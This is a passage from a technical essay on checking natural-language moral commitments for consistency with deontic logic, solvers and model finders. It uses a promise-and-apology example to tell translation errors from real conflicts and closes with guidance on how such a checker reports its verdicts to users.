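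On their own, 4, 5 and 6 give P(l ∨ p) and O¬w. Since l → w holds in every world, O¬w implies O¬l. But P(l ∨ p) requires only one ideal world with an apology of either kind. A single ideal world in which you apologise in person and write no letter makes all the formulas true. The solver therefore returns "satisfiable", even though the commitments both permit and forbid a letter of apology.

The repaired translation uses the two-place operator and splits the permission:

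1. Ok
2. O(¬a|k)
3. O(a|¬k)
4. P(l|¬k) and P(p|¬k)
5. O(¬w|¬k)
6. ¬k

To show that 1, 2, 3 and 6 are consistent, we rank the worlds:

- Best: you keep the promise, do not apologise and write no letter.
- Second: you break it, apologise in person and write no letter.
- Worst: everything else.

You keep the promise in the best world, so Ok is true. The best world where you keep it has no apology, and the best world where you break it has one. If, in the actual world, you have broken the promise and not yet apologised, all four formulas are true and the false alarm is gone.

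The conflict about letters now appears:

7. O(¬w|¬k), from commitment 5.
8. ¬w entails ¬l in every world, so O(¬l|¬k).
9. P(l|¬k) means ¬O(¬l|¬k), which contradicts line 8.

These steps do not use line 6, so a program can report the conflict before anyone has broken a promise. The ranking above also makes commitment 5 and P(p|¬k) true, so if the ban stays, only the permission to apologise by letter has to be removed to restore consistency.

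With that permission set aside, the remaining formulas pass the other three checks. Each is independent of the rest. For example, line 5 fails but the others hold if the second-best worlds include a letter as well as an apology in person. For the third check, Ok and ¬k together show the breach, and O(a|¬k) gives the present duty to apologise. However, lines 1 and 2 still imply O¬a by deontic detachment, so a program that asked what you ought to do, without mentioning the broken promise, would advise you not to apologise. Finally, neither Oz nor O(z|¬k) follows, because the ranking does not constrain z, whereas the naive translation does imply Oz.

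### What an example shows a reader

A model finder such as Nitpick can produce a situation in which all the formulas are true. Someone who cannot read the formulas may still see that the situation is wrong.

Suppose the translator had given both conditional duties about apologising narrow scope: k → O¬a and ¬k → Oa. The first four formulas that matter, these two with Ok and ¬k, are consistent, and a model finder might return two worlds:

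| World | Promise | Apology |
|---|---|---|
| Actual | Broken | None |
| Ideal | Kept | Made |

Anyone who holds commitment 2 will object to the second row, because in an ideal world nobody apologises for a promise they have kept. They can spot the mistranslation this way without knowing what scope is. Asking for another example would not help the translator, since every ideal world these formulas allow has the same flaw.

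A *countermodel* shows how a conclusion can fail to follow from the premises. If both duties have wide scope and we test whether you ought to apologise now, the model finder returns an ideal world where you keep the promise and do not apologise. The reader expected a duty to apologise, but the countermodel contains no world where anyone has broken a promise and made amends. This suggests that the formula does not specify what to do after a breach.

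Questions from people who did not write the formulas can also help find errors. Benzmüller and colleagues discussed unfinished formalisations in class and report that, more than once, a student's difficulty or question uncovered a real fault, which led them to correct a definition or add a missing premise. This is their impression from small classes, and they did not measure the effect. They also note that Nitpick's raw output is inconvenient for large models, so a program for general users should draw the worlds or describe them in sentences.

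One model that looks right proves little about the formulas, because they may have other models that look wrong. Requesting models of particular situations, such as one where the agent breaks a duty, is therefore better than accepting the first model that the model finder returns.

### When two encodings agree

Another test is to encode the same commitments in a second way. With breach variables, the four duties about promises become b₁ = ¬k, b₂ = k ∧ a, b₃ = ¬k ∧ ¬a and b₅ = ¬k ∧ w. Given ¬k, you can avoid the last three breaches by apologising without writing a letter. Under this encoding, as under the two-place operator, there is no contradiction among the first three commitments and the fact.

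The two encodings at first give different results for letters, because breach variables do not represent permissions. The program can fill this gap by also checking, for each permission, whether the permitted act is possible without breaking a duty that is still open. Given ¬k and l, the link l → w makes b₅ true, so a letter fails the check, while an apology in person passes. The difference came from a missing query, not a mistake about the commitments, and finding such gaps is often the most useful thing a second encoding can do.

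If the encodings in two logics give the same verdict, an error in one logic is less likely, but both encodings came from the same reading of the sentences. If the person who wrote "do not write letters" meant letters other than an apology, both encodings will contain a conflict that does not exist in what the person meant.

Translating formulas back into English has the same weakness. Clark and Katz (2026) point out in *FOL-Proof* that it can preserve a systematic error from the original translation. For example, of the naive formulas above, O(k → ¬a) becomes "it ought to be that if you keep the promise, you do not apologise", and P(l ∨ p) becomes "you may apologise by letter or in person". Both are close to the original sentences, so comparing the English versions would not reveal the errors that caused the false alarm and the missed conflict.

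Clark and Katz instead check the language model's formula with a hand-built grammar of English. The grammar produces the possible readings of a sentence without a language model, and a solver tests whether the formula is equivalent to any of them. The program can abstain when the analysis is incomplete. Among rejected formulas, feedback raised the share that a language model could repair from 4.8% to 22.8%, and showing the model the closest acceptable reading raised it to 62.6%.

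The method covers ordinary first-order logic, which has no operator for "ought". A deontic version would help with single sentences but might still accept WN, because each formula in WN is a possible reading of its own sentence and the problem comes from combining them.

Disagreement between readings can be useful. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) exposes an ambiguous requirement by producing several encodings that a solver can show are not equivalent. For the permission about apologies, P(l ∨ p|¬k) is not equivalent to the pair P(l|¬k), P(p|¬k), and only the pair conflicts with the ban on letters. This difference is a reason for the program to ask which reading was meant.

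### Triage for an "inconsistent" verdict

Before the user sees an "inconsistent" verdict, someone should confirm that the commitments themselves conflict and that the conflict is not a result of how they were formalized. The checks below start with the explanations that are most common and easiest to test.

1. Reduce the contradiction to as few sentences as possible, by removing one at a time and testing again. If a person or a language model announced the contradiction, run the solver on the formulas.
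2. Look among these sentences for a primary duty, its breach and a contrary-to-duty obligation. If all three are there, suspect the translation.
3. Sort the conditional duties again and retranslate all of them in the same form. Check that facts about what people did hold only in the actual world, and that each exception appears in the duty it limits. Then repeat the four checks.
4. Look for a free choice axiom, or any rule that turns a derived "or" into two permissions. If the contradiction disappears without it, split the permissions in the original sentences instead.
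5. If the contradiction remains, describe the reading in plain words to the person who holds the commitments, and ask whether it is what they meant.
6. If they confirm it, report a conflict. Ask which commitment matters more, unless the list already settles this.

Nokhiz and colleagues describe two answers from a language model about how a library should divide its money. One answer makes it obligatory to fund the smaller branches evenly. The other, they argue, contradicts this by making it permissible to favour the busy branches. But in their formulas, this permission follows only if someone takes a utilitarian view and the busy branches do get priority, and no formula asserts either condition. The formulas also don't rule out both funding the smaller branches evenly and favouring the busy ones, so a solver would return "satisfiable".

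Part of this work can be automated. *SymDiag* (2026) checks a language model's reasoning step by step and tries to separate real errors from translation errors. It translates each step into formulas, restates the step in a second branch, and flags it if the two branches imply incompatible formulas. In a moral checker, such a flag should send the program back to step 3 before it reports a fault in anyone's values.

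In the promise example, the first contradiction goes no further than step 3. The conflict about letters reaches step 5, where there are three likely answers:

- The speaker did not know which kind of apology was allowed. The permission becomes P(l ∨ p|¬k), there is no conflict, and it follows that you may apologise in person.
- The ban was not meant to cover apologies. It becomes O(w → l|¬k), meaning that any letter you write must be the apology, and again there is no conflict.
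- The speaker meant both sentences as they stand. The conflict is real, and the speaker has to change one of them.

### What the user should receive

A user needs enough information to disagree with the program's verdict. The word "inconsistent" alone doesn't help much, and neither does an unsat core in symbols. Feng and colleagues' tool prints only the rules involved, highlights the clauses that cause the conflict and describes a situation in which it arises. In one example, a patient has fallen and the robot has called for support. One rule then requires the robot to keep the patient company, and another forbids it. The users said the highlighted clauses and the concrete situation helped them understand the problem.

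For the promise example, a report could contain the following:

| Part of the report | Entry |
|---|---|
| Verdict | One conflict, between commitments 4 and 5 |
| Original words | "You may apologise by letter or in person"; "do not write letters" |
| When it arises | Whenever you have broken a promise |
| How the program read them | You may choose either kind of apology; the ban covers all letters |
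| What would change the verdict | The speaker did not know which kind was allowed, or the ban does not cover apologies |
| Duty broken | To keep your promise (commitment 1) |
| What to do now | Apologise (commitment 3); an apology in person breaks none of these rules |
| Added assumption | An apology by letter is a letter |
| Not a conflict | Commitments 1, 2 and 3, although you broke the promise |

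The breach and the conflict are on separate lines because the user can make up for a breach but has to change the list to resolve a conflict. The report should state the added assumption because the conflict depends on it and the user never wrote it down.

To fill in the second line, the program has to record which sentence each formula came from. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) describes a system that does this for rules about who may use which data. The system stores each rule with the identifier of its source sentence and automatically flags doubtful rules, and a person accepts or corrects the draft before it takes effect. A moral checker could work the same way, with the person who holds the commitments as the reviewer.

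The users in Feng and colleagues' study also wanted suggestions for fixing the problems. A program that offers them should not suggest deletion first. When users resolved an issue, they added a rule 60% of the time, refined an existing one 23% of the time, and removed one only 10% of the time. Most of the issues were gaps, which are naturally fixed by adding rules, so the figures for conflicts alone may differ. Still, adding an exception, as in "do not write letters, except to apologise", will often be closer to what someone meant than dropping the ban.

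A "consistent" verdict also needs a report, which should list the readings the program used, the situations it tested and any sentence it could not translate. The user can assess a claim like "No conflict found among these 12 commitments, in the 9 situations tested". If the program could not determine whether a sentence was an exception or a contrary-to-duty obligation, the verdict should be "unclear", followed by a question whose answer would settle it.
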